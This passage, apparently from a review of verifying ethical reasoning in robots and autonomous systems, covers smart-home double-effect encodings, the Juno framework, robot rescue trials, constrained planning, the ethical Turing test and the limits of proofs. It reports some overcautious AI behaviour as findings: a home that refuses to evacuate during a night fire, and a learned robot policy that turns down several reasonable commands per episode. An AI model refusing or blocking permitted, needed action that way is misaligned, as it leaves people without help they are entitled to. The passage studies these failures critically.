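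But-for causation can also make the condition too lenient. Suppose the original model had two lamps in the hall, each with a utility of −1, and the home turned on both. Neither lamp would be a but-for cause of people seeing, because the other would still light the hall. The evacuation would then meet the condition on means, although it used twice as much electricity as one lamp would. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge a similar gap when someone shoots a person already dying of poison, since the shot is not a but-for cause of the death.

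Lindner and colleagues' 2019 test for whole plans tries every combination. It can handle a room lit by both a lamp and a candle because both make the same fact true, "the room is lit". But it would still miss the two hall lamps if the model used a separate fact for each, because the test removes only one fact at a time.

### What stakeholders can approve

Supporters of explicit rules often claim that stakeholders can read the values in an encoding and sign off on them. One could then call the system correct by construction and skip further verification. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. In plain English, the encoding amounts to five statements:

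- Having the lights on has a small cost.
- Getting people to safety is worth much more.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People can leave if the home starts an evacuation and they can see.
- The home must not use something bad to achieve something good.

Most people would probably approve of each line on its own. They would notice the refusal to evacuate only if they combined the lines and worked out what happens in a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the conditions of double effect themselves.

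They had even seen the condition on means block an action in a smart home before. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a poster by the four researchers who later wrote the software, describe a home at Christmas where a mother still has presents to wrap. The home can turn on a video game, which is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. It can also remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing:

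| Principle | Choice |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Turn on the game, so that the mother watches her favourite show |
| Kantian | Turn on the game and remind her, because the child benefits from the presents |
| Double effect | Do nothing, because the other options use something bad to achieve something good |

The poster presents doing nothing as the correct answer under double effect. The fire case has the same structure, but doing nothing there is plainly unacceptable. Bentzen and colleagues suggest handling disagreements between principles by consulting a person, who may be asleep during a fire at night, or by letting one principle override the others.

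HERA can also represent uncertainty about what people value. It holds several models with different utilities, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities when people praise or condemn an outcome. This feature would not have exposed the problem, because nobody disputed that electricity is a small cost and safety is a large benefit.

A scenario property can expose this problem because it specifies what should happen without mentioning means or intentions. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the home always chooses to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever the other background facts. A resident can approve that requirement without knowing what a but-for cause is. Dennis lists such overriding safety concerns, along with legal constraints, as "sanity checks", separate from detailed tests of particular cases.

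In a keynote lecture, Dennis says that model checking typically finds errors in how priorities or behaviour are specified for situations where several events coincide. The refusal to evacuate fits this description because it occurs only when there is both a fire and darkness. Finding the error does not settle how to correct the encoding, and the four researchers could not agree on a repair.

Designers could instead question stakeholders more rigorously before writing the encoding, but Dennis and Fisher say this isn't always possible, because a home might adapt to its occupants' values as it learns them. They suggest that such a home could recheck its rules against standard scenarios after each change and warn its occupants if their preferences conflict with ordinary ethical standards.

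### Updating the rules

Even without learning, an encoding may have to change during the day. People usually need to see in the evening, for example, but not when they are asleep. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, propose a general way to handle such changes. They treat an ethical reasoner as a function:

ER(situation, encoding, actions) = recommended or permitted actions.

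The encoding can contain utilities, obligations, prohibitions or anything else the reasoner uses. A context covers all the individual situations that require the same encoding.

Each context has a specification ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard formula φ is true when the context applies, and the update function f turns one encoding into another. Ethan also allowed rankings to differ between contexts, but they came from an outside source whose workings were left unspecified.

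Dennis and colleagues illustrate the idea with an energy saver that checks the house every ten minutes. If a light is on, it works out the utility of switching it off and does so if the result is above zero:

| Context | Lights off | Effect on visibility | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | None, because of daylight | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0, because nobody needs to see | 1 | Switch off |

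The example also shows that a missing context can lead to a dangerous choice. If people turned on the lights to escape from a fire at night, this energy saver would turn them off at its next check. Its designers would need to add a fire context that again treated poor visibility as a serious problem.

### Juno

Juno is Dennis and colleagues' implementation of this framework. It places a HERA reasoner inside a BDI agent, which repeats the following cycle:

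1. The agent takes in new information and infers further beliefs from it.
2. It returns to a default model and applies the update for every context whose guard is true.
3. It builds a HERA model from the result, and HERA works out which actions are permissible.
4. It selects a permissible action. If there are none, it selects "do nothing".
5. It carries out its selection and removes any beliefs that the action makes obsolete.

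Each cycle starts from the default model, so a context stops affecting the model once it ends. An update can change utilities and how consequences affect people. It can also add goals or facts but can't remove them, so designers have to keep the default model minimal.

An update can't change the mechanisms either. Nallur objected in 2020 that people have to build HERA's causal models in advance and that an agent can't revise them for a new environment. Juno only partly answers this objection. It can account for a change in how bad it is to leave the house, but not for a locked door that now prevents people from leaving, unless the designers included locked doors in the mechanisms.

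Several contexts can apply at once, which caused trouble for separately ranked lists of concerns. Juno requires any two contexts that can overlap to agree on every value they both set. One of Dennis and colleagues' examples gives being awake at night a utility of −1. A designer might want to set this to 0 in a fire, when the alarm should wake people. Since a fire can happen at night, the two updates would conflict, and the designer would have to restrict the −1 to nights without a fire. Juno's requirement prevents the order of the updates from affecting the result, but it does not show that the resulting values are sensible.

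Dennis and colleagues also reduce how much users have to specify. Kantian reasoning in HERA requires users to list the goals of each action, which they found hard to do. Juno needs only the goals of the whole system, and treats one of these as a goal of an action if the action is a but-for cause of it. Applying the same method to intentions in the double-effect model would fill the gap in the printed version. If safety were a system goal, an evacuation that made people safe would automatically count as aiming at safety.

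Another of their examples, published three years before the account of the refusal to evacuate, assigns the −1 to electricity consumption instead of to the lights. In their case study, leaving the house has a small negative value by default, which the fire context changes to 0. Under double effect, that change would remove the problem that Dennis's slides describe with leaving the house.

### What Dennis and colleagues checked

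The case study is a smart home that can turn on the lights or a games console, or evacuate the house. Its contexts include night, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap presents. Dennis and colleagues built one agent with a utilitarian reasoner and another with a Kantian one.

The Kantian reasoner forbids using a person merely as a means. A person counts as a means if the action affects them through a consequence that the goal depends on, and as an end if they benefit from one of the goals. When the children are noisy, the utilitarian agent turns on the console whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian agent does so only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents but gain nothing from the parent watching television.

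The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so on a quiet evening it cannot rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the remaining actions.

They report three main properties:

| Property | How they established it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from doing nothing, the agent performs only actions that HERA has judged permissible | From the definition of the cycle | Holds for Juno agents |
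| Every value that an update can change comes from the default model or from a context that applies | From the definition of the cycle | Holds for Juno agents |
| If the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate | The AJPF model checker | Proved for the utilitarian and Kantian agents |

A home that did nothing during a fire would satisfy the first property, because doing nothing is exempt. It could satisfy the second as well, since that property concerns where the values come from and not what they lead to. Only the fire property would reveal the refusal. In AJPF's language it reads

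□(B fire → ◇D evacuate),

where ◇ means "eventually" (written F earlier) and D means that the agent has attempted an action.

To check the evacuation property, AJPF varies which contexts apply and tries every sequence of changes between them. If a user changes the rules, perhaps to allow more screen time, AJPF can check the property again and return any sequence of events in which the home no longer evacuates. Rechecking matters for safety rules that should hold whatever an individual user prefers.

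Dennis and colleagues report no such proof for a double-effect agent. The two agents they checked have no condition against bad means, so the small drawback of turning on the lights could not block a rescue. With Dennis and Fisher's published utilities, a utilitarian agent would turn on the lights and evacuate, because that option has the highest total utility.

A home could satisfy the fire property without getting anyone out, because the property requires only an attempt to evacuate. For example, the home could start an evacuation in the dark, when nobody can see well enough to leave. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit. A stricter property would require the home to attempt the evacuation within a fixed number of cycles and while people can see.

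## Trials with robots and judgements by people

A model checker takes a robot's predictions as given. If the robot wrongly predicts that a person will stop, or works out the right action too late to take it, the person can get hurt even though a proof about the robot's choices holds. Physical trials can reveal such faults.

### Keeping another robot out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested their consequence engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The arena measured 220 by 180 cm and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. The ethical robot, called A, had to reach a goal beyond the hole. A second e-puck, called H, stood in for a person. H drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, but it turned away from anything close to its infrared sensors, so A could save H by getting in its way.

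Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves for A, looking ten seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to both robots. Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case of four moves, where 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole:

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
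| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A goes right, risking a collision, because that move is the least dangerous for the person. It would consider only its own safety if every move left the person equally safe.

When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, made H turn away and then continued to its goal in every run. Winfield and colleagues do not report how many runs they did in these two trials.

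A's predictions were slightly wrong because the engine assumed that H would keep its speed and direction, but H did not drive perfectly straight. The engine recalculated the predictions from the robots' latest positions every half second, so the error shrank as A approached.

The set-up simplified A's task in other ways. Overhead cameras supplied the positions, a laptop ran the simulations, and the hole never moved. The rescue also relied on H's reflex to turn away, whereas a person might walk around A and fall into the hole.

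### Two robots in danger

Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. The paper reports that A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post, gives the counts:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A saved both | 3 | 9% |
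| A saved one | 16 | 48% |
| A saved neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where robot A saved neither of the other robots, it had enough time to save one. Videos showed that it set off towards one, detected that the other was in danger, turned towards that one and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering, though he concedes that the robot has no mind.

The engine kept no record of its previous decision and started afresh every half second. This had corrected A's predictions in the earlier trial, but now it let A abandon a rescue it had begun. Winfield and colleagues were more surprised by the successes, since nothing in the controller favoured either stand-in. They attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger first and acted on it.

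Each half-second choice could follow the rule, because heading for H was as good as heading for H2. A proof that the robot never takes an action worse than another it knows of could therefore hold in all 14 failures. The grid model that Dennis and colleagues checked in 2015 did not show the problem either. On the grid, at least one person always survived, and both survived in about 28% of runs. In the arena, at least one survived in 58% of runs and both in 9%. The two set-ups also differed in other ways. For example, people on the grid moved towards the hole only half the time.

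Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whose life comes first, but nothing distinguished H from H2. A rule to finish whichever rescue A had started would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 runs, which is better than saving neither under any ranking that gives weight to harming people.

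### Five scenarios with humanoid robots

For their 2019 trials, Bremner and colleagues used two NAO humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot had the ethical controller and the other stood in for a person. Two objects were on the far side, one of which the designers had labelled dangerous. Four cameras tracked everything 30 times a second, and the ethical robot compared its options about once a second.

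| Scenario | The stand-in | The ethical robot's task | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | Its own goal is the dangerous object | Walked to the safe object |
| Obedience | Stands still | It has an order to go to the dangerous object | Walked to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | Walks towards danger | Its own goal is the safe object | Stopped the stand-in, then walked to the safe object |
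| Rescue despite an order | Walks towards danger | It has an order to go to the dangerous object | Stopped the stand-in, then walked to the dangerous object |
| Rescue with tie-breaks | Walks towards danger | Its own goal is the safe object | Stopped the stand-in nearer the danger, then walked to the safe object |

The first two scenarios differ only in whether the goal came from an order, so they show that Asimov's second law changed the robot's behaviour.

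The robot also had an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorders in aircraft. It logged the robots' positions, the options, their predicted scores, the controller's beliefs and the comparisons behind each choice. In the first rescue, the robot had five options. It could go to either of the two objects or to one of three points where it could intercept the stand-in. According to the log, going to either object or to the furthest interception point would have let the stand-in get too close to danger. The controller had no belief that a person had given an order, so it skipped the second law. It chose the nearer of the two remaining points because that point kept the robot further from danger.

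When the robot carried out a rescue despite an order, the log showed that the interception points had poor obedience scores and that the first law overrode them. Since the log holds both the predictions and the tracked positions, an investigator could tell whether a failed rescue came from a bad prediction or a bad rule.

The trials showed that the robot misjudged walking times, so in the first rescue it approached the stand-in from the side instead of waiting in its path. The rescue still succeeded because the robot kept replanning. In the last scenario, a tie-break favoured the interception point with the longer wait, and the spare time allowed the robot to reach the stand-in's path first.

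In that scenario, Bremner and colleagues both turned on the tie-breaks and reduced the distance that counted as safe from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. At 1.5 metres, the robot would have picked the nearer point again under the third law, and the tie-break would never have applied. The better interception therefore came partly from accepting a smaller safety margin.

Bremner and colleagues report one run of each scenario, which they describe as representative of several. They do not report how many runs they did or whether any failed. The stand-in moved at about 2 cm per second, roughly a seventieth of normal walking speed. A person walking normally would cover most of the 1.5-metre margin between one decision and the next. No scenario put two people in danger, so the trials don't show whether this controller would hesitate as the 2014 one did.

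### Moral constraints in a planning problem

Both of these controllers choose only where the robot should head next. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply ethics to a whole policy, which covers every state of a Markov decision process. Their planner solves

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected reward of policy π for doing its task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral. The planner works with numbers μ(s, a), which give the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The reward is a linear function of these numbers. The planner can use linear programming, a standard and fast method, as long as the moral constraint is linear too. Svegliato and colleagues give three constraints of this kind, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

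- Divine command theory: the policy must never take an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- Prima facie duties: each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- Virtue ethics: in each state, the policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar took there.

In all three, no amount of time saved can justify breaching the constraint. The first constraint has unlimited priority, so an aircraft that always has some tiny chance of hitting a person would have no permissible policy. The second avoids this problem, but it adds the penalties together, so enough minor breaches can count as much as a serious one.

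Svegliato and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car crossing a city. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it, and each road had a 0.2 chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. They measured the "price of morality", which is the value lost by obeying the constraint, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy:

| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
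|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Copy a cautious driver who also avoids highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second and fifth rows come from different theories but match because the fastest driving they allow is the same. Designers can use these figures to see how much a constraint reduces performance before they adopt it. They can't use them to detect bad predictions, because the simulated city behaved exactly as the planner's model assumed. Svegliato and colleagues warn that in the real world, compliance depends on the accuracy of that model and of the moral requirements.

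### Seven developers and two methods

The refusal to evacuate the smart home came from a mistake in writing down the ethics. Svegliato and colleagues ran a user study that measures how well people do this. Seven planning and robotics experts, who knew Markov decision processes but not ethics, had to give the car two requirements:

- In expectation, it may commit at most one minor violation, meaning driving at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic.
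- It must never drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

Each expert did this twice, in random order, once by changing the car's reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the prima facie framework.

All the policies developed with the framework met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of those developed with the reward function failed, because some were fast but committed more than one violation, while others committed fewer violations but wasted time. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes with the reward function.

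The task suited the framework, whose tolerance directly sets a limit on expected violations. A reward function can penalise each violation according to how bad it is, but has no setting for how many to allow. A different requirement might have produced a smaller difference, and seven people are too few to estimate the size of the difference. The experts also received the requirements in clear English, so the study tested whether people can encode a requirement correctly, but not whether they would have chosen the right one.

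### The ethical Turing test

Designers can check the requirements themselves by asking people to judge the machine's choices. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2018) argue that explicit principles, drawn from a consensus of ethicists, should guide autonomous systems. GenEth has learned several such principles, which they tested with an "Ethical Turing Test". A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, but the test does not specify how many.

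Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains, one domain for each principle under test. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. About 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project. If the ethicists agreed with the system on every training case, they agreed on only about 39 of the 56 answers about new cases, or 70%. If the project's own ethicist agreed on all 28 questions, the other four agreed on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%.

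The total also doesn't show how the 17 mismatches were distributed. A single ethicist could have dissented on each of 17 questions, which would be reassuring because the system's answer would have matched the majority's every time. But all five ethicists could instead have rejected the system's answer on three questions, with two other dissents elsewhere, and that would point to three faults in the principles.

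When experts disagree, a high score may be impossible. If five ethicists split three to two, a machine can match at most three of them, and matching those three shows only which side it takes. A fair benchmark would be how often the ethicists agreed with one another. A machine that met it would be doing as well as another ethicist, though all of them could still be wrong.

Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use such machines. Similarly, the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) treats the lack of an agreed standard as a minor practical problem as long as designers keep machines to everyday decisions and away from complex dilemmas. This is a reasonable answer for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, but a weaker one for an aircraft that has no safe place to land.

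The survey mentions experts as a way to avoid relying on a mistaken or self-serving majority, but the people who live with a robot also have to accept it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, rated written scenes in which a robot received an unsafe command. The robot obeyed, refused out of concern for people, or refused and suggested something safer.

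Simulations in the same work show a trade-off that such judgements could help settle:

| Policy | Unsafe rate | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 70.2% | 0 | None |
| Refuse if the risk is high | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

The learned policy was far safer, but it refused about four reasonable commands per episode, compared with about one for the simple rule. Its trust score of 0.98 came from the simulation, and people might trust a real robot less if it refused four of their reasonable requests.

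### Recent trials and missing deployments

Dyoub and Lisi observe that most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. The most recent trials are more systematic but still small.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies when–then–unless rules to a care robot while it operates. Experts reviewed the rules and found gaps. One rule requires the robot to respect the user's privacy when a training session starts. After the review, the rule also covers the case where the user wants the door shut but the room is too warm, and the robot now asks what the user prefers. The experts' comments also led to a new rule for users who complain during an exercise. Proving that the robot obeyed the original rules would not have revealed either gap. The work ends with a proof of concept on a real robot.

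*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) tested a simulated TIAGo robot that is serving one person when another interrupts. The test used ten fictional users, each with their own ethical preferences. Each user interrupted each of the others once, which gave 90 cases, and the robot made the expected choice in all of them. But the researchers had computed the expected choices from the same user profiles, so the result shows that the program follows its specification, not that real users would accept its choices.

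None of these trials tested a robot with explicit ethical reasoning over months of ordinary use among people who did not build it. Companies may be running such robots without publishing results, but unpublished results cannot support a claim about safety.

The nearest case is *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025), though it is a different kind of project. It placed a social robot called ARI in a university reception and asked the people who used it for their views. Users could see ARI as safe, trustworthy and ethically transparent, but the trial also exposed problems with accessibility and inclusion. The project addressed ethics through the design process, with measures such as storing data locally, so in Moor's terms ARI is closer to an implicit ethical agent than to an explicit one.

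### How many runs are enough

Suppose the 2014 robot had saved someone in all 33 runs. Its true failure rate could still have been almost 9%, because a robot that fails 9% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 33 runs without a failure. If a robot completes n runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 successful runs. Showing that it fails less than once in ten million takes about 30 million, which would last 19 years at about 20 seconds per run, not counting the time to reset the robots.

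Even that many runs would support the claim only for conditions like those in the arena. Adding a third stand-in or using a faster one would require new trials. Model checking also covers rare combinations, but only for the inputs and properties that someone has thought of.

Trials can help with this. The videos of the 14 failures suggest a property that the earlier checks lacked:

□(B rescuing(h) → (B rescuing(h) U (B safe(h) ∨ B lost(h)))).

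Once the robot starts to rescue h, it must continue until it believes that h is safe or beyond help. A model checker could test this requirement for every order in which the two dangers might arise, and a controller that forgets its last decision would fail. Designers would still have to decide on exceptions, such as when a robot rescuing one person detects five others in danger.

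## What a proof of ethical choice depends on

A robot could satisfy this property and still abandon someone in danger, because it might wrongly believe that the person is safe. Every proof about an ethical chooser has limits of this kind. They are easier to see when the guarantee is written as a conditional. If

1. the machine's beliefs about its situation are true,
2. the annotations list each plan's violations correctly,
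3. the list of options includes the best one available,
4. the ranking is right, and
5. the lower-level control carries out the chosen plan,

then the machine takes the least bad option.

Model checking can show that the agent picks the best-ranked plan from the labelled list it receives, but not that any of the five conditions holds.

### One landing and five faults

When all five conditions hold, the low-fuel aircraft lands on the road rather than in either field. The table shows cases where only one condition fails.

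| Broken condition | Fault | What the proof still shows | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The gauge shows ten minutes of fuel, but five remain and the road is eight minutes away | The road was the best landing if the gauge was right | The aircraft comes down among houses |
| Annotations | The planner labels the road as empty, but cyclists are using it | No other landing had a better label | The aircraft hits a cyclist |
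| Options | The planner misses an empty field | The road was the best of the three landings on the list | The aircraft damages the road needlessly |
| Ranking | Someone has swapped the ranks of people and infrastructure | The agent followed the ranking it had | The aircraft lands among people |
| Control | The autopilot drifts in a crosswind | The agent selected the road | The aircraft comes down in the field with people |

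The proof holds in all five cases, but in the second, one missing label put the road at the top of the list even though it was the worst landing. Labelled correctly, the road would have been {5, 4, 2}, which is worse than {5, 2} for the field with people and {4, 3, 2, 1} for the power lines.

Some faults stay hidden for a long time. If the planner's options had included an empty field where landing violated nothing, the aircraft would have landed there under any ranking, and nobody would have noticed that the ranks were swapped.

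Engineers can estimate how often the four factual conditions fail. If each fails in at most one emergency in 100, all four hold in at least 96% of emergencies, even if the failures are related. The proof cannot improve that figure, because it rules out a different kind of error, mistakes in the agent's own comparison. The ranking has no such failure rate, because people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

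### What the machine tried to do

The 2016 claim by Dennis and colleagues covers only the agent's beliefs, because the agent cannot check the labels it receives. A claim about the actual landing would also need a proof about the planner, the sensors and the weather.

Defenders of this approach argue that the narrower claim is the one that matters for assigning responsibility. *Verifying autonomous systems* compares the agent with a person, whose behaviour we call safe if they consider all the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. It expresses the basic rule as

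B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ,

where I means that the agent intends something. If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

The low-fuel aircraft could not land under this rule, because it believes every landing risks something bad. With a ranking, it can instead follow a weaker rule of never intending anything worse than necessary.

*Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) describes the aim as verifying what a system tries to do and why it decided to try. This helps investigators after an accident. If the aircraft hit a cyclist and its records showed that the road's label listed no risk to people, they would examine the planner and its map. If the label did list that risk, they would examine the ranking and the other options. In the cases the proof covers, they can set aside the agent's comparison and concentrate on the five conditions, which may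 be the work of five different companies.

However, the comparison with people has a weakness, because we also blame people for failing to look. An aircraft with its camera switched off would never knowingly land on anyone, so it could satisfy a property about its beliefs. Charisi and colleagues point out that certifying a person for a responsible job involves examining their understanding and skills, not only their intentions. *Verifying autonomous systems* accepts this and treats the accuracy and reliability of the agent's beliefs as a second subject for analysis, which needs other methods.

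Its satellite example shows how the two analyses fit together. Nobody can prove that a satellite will never leave its path. A model checker can prove that once the agent believes it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. Engineers then have to show separately that the sensors will detect the departure and that

A go_to_path → ◇on_path,

where A means that the agent carries out an action. In words, if the agent orders the manoeuvre, the satellite eventually gets back on its path. If the thrusters can break beyond repair, this assumption fails and only a weaker property is provable: eventually, the agent either always believes that it is on the path or has reported a problem to ground control.

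### Fetzer's argument

The five conditions leave out the computer itself. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove that a program will perform correctly on a physical machine. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the angry dispute that followed a year later. As Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, explains, workers in the field had made strong claims. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had written that, in principle, deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer's argument against such claims runs roughly as follows:

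1. Program verification aims to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
3. A running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn how physical machines behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Fetzer concluded that pursuing such guarantees would achieve little and could do a lot of harm.

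Fetzer's critics Bevier, Smith and Young rejected the first step. They said verifiers want highly accurate predictions, not certainty, and physical circuits behave so much like their logical descriptions that the difference hardly matters. Two other critics, Dobson and Randell, thought verifiers had oversold their work, but also that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the evidence for believing that it does.

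Barwise traced much of the dispute to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A correctness theorem is about a model, and as in any other applied mathematics, it applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits the machine. Barwise thought models of computers fit better than most because people build computers and understand them well.

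Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is trivially true, the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. But it also follows that "verified" means little until someone reads the specification, a problem familiar from vacuous proofs.

Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. His example is seL4, an operating system core whose functions all have proofs. Its engineers still test code that the proofs assume to be correct, configurations they do not cover, timing, and how seL4 works with other software. They also test whether its interface does what people intended.

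Fetzer was right that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do. His argument adds a sixth condition, that the aircraft's computer must run the program as the model checker did. A faulty processor could produce a different choice from the one AJPF checked. This condition is probably the safest of the six to assume, because engineers have far more experience with processors than with planners that label landing sites.

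A proof is best seen as one part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Farrell and colleagues describe the safety work for a drone that inspects underground mines and must find its own way back if it loses its signal. The work combined hazard analysis, safety requirements, laboratory experiments and a simulated mine with people and other obstacles. It also analysed dependent failures, in which several things go wrong together. The aircraft would need the same analysis, because an out-of-date map could both hide the empty field and show a busy road as empty.

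### The semantic gap

Some annotations involve a moral judgement as well as a fact. In Drechsler and Plump's example, an assistant advising a user can either apply misleading emotional pressure or present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. Their program ranks the second option higher because the first violates autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60).

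The program receives the situation as a list of yes-or-no facts. A separate component has already determined whether emotional pressure makes "manipulates a person" true. If that component missed the manipulation and the loss of autonomy, neither option would have a recorded violation and the program would report a tie. Its comparison would be correct, but the user could end up under pressure. Drechsler and Plump call this a central boundary of the formal approach, and their guarantee holds only if the real situation is translated correctly into facts.

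The size of the gap depends on the value. People rarely dispute whether an aircraft has hit someone. They could more easily disagree about whether an assistant is informing or pressuring a hesitant user when it says that most people in the same position accept the offer. The answer may depend on whether the claim is true, why the assistant made it and how vulnerable the user is.

Charisi and colleagues argue that a machine can use an abstract term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. For example, designers could define manipulation as making a false statement to change a decision, and a verifier could then check a program against that definition. The check would help show that the program meets the definition, but the definition would still omit manipulation that misleads people with true statements.

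### Remedies and the conditions they address

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and responds when a stated requirement fails. It mainly addresses the control condition. On the aircraft, a monitor could compare the actual flight path with the approach to the road and have the agent choose again if the aircraft drifted. It could also check some of the agent's beliefs, for example by comparing the fuel gauge with the amount of fuel the engine should have burned.

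Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Unverified probabilistic software steers the robot, while a separate BDI agent stops the robot whenever it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent with AJPF and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify how the agent connects to the rest of the robot. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

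The proofs do not cover the processing of sensor data, the software that carries messages between components or the safety of the robot as a whole. In the simulation, the monitor reads the same laser scan as the navigation software, so if the laser missed a pipe, both would have the same wrong data. The robot also needs time to brake. At 1 metre per second it covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, so it could hit the obstacle even if the agent ordered a stop at once. An emergency stop, like a governor's veto, is no use to an aircraft in flight.

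Probabilistic checks of sensing address the beliefs and annotations. For example, a camera might fail to detect people in 2% of occupied fields and never raise a false alarm. If one field in 20 is occupied, about one in 950 of the fields it reports as empty has people in it. During a festival, when half the fields are occupied, the figure is about one in 50. The camera's test results are therefore of limited use without information about where the aircraft will fly.

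The property can also include probabilities. *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes checking that an agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. In Fisher's patient-care example, if a patient is in danger, the controller must believe with 95% probability that a helper robot will want to assist within two minutes. A proof would establish how confident the controller is, but an overconfident controller could pass, so engineers would have to compare its estimates with what happens in practice.

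Re-verification checks the ranking, which is especially important when a machine learns it from users. Dennis and Fisher suggest rechecking a learned ranking against standard scenarios. This would catch the swapped ranks on the aircraft, as long as one scenario offered only the road and the field with people. A scenario with the road and the power lines would miss the fault, because the aircraft chooses the road under either ranking. Someone other than the users also has to write the scenarios, or the check may confirm only that the machine learned what the users taught it.

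Independent testing can address the annotations, the options, the control and the computer. Testers who had surveyed an area themselves could count how often the planner missed a safe field or mislabelled a road. Of the four remedies, only this one deals directly with missing options, because the other three start from what the machine has already found. But a few successful runs prove little. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Charisi and colleagues recommend generating and refining tests systematically to cover a wide range of practical situations.

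### A verified machine with a bad ranking

A proof works equally well for a good ranking and a terrible one, so verification can make a machine more reliable at causing harm.

Charisi and colleagues describe several routes to such a machine. Someone can build it deliberately, break into the code of an existing one, or change its behaviour by interacting with it. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make morally questionable statements, and the company withdrew it 16 hours after launch. People can also undermine a machine without meaning to. Children who discover that driverless cars slow down near them might start slowing them down for fun, and the delays might eventually lead someone to disable the safeguard.

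Drechsler and Plump suggest adding security rules, such as allowing only authenticated people to change the priorities and never letting untrusted input modify the specification. These rules would protect a sound ranking from outsiders, but not from an authorised owner who wanted a harmful one. Stopping such an owner requires somebody independent who can read the ranking and refuse to approve the machine.

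### What regulators ask for

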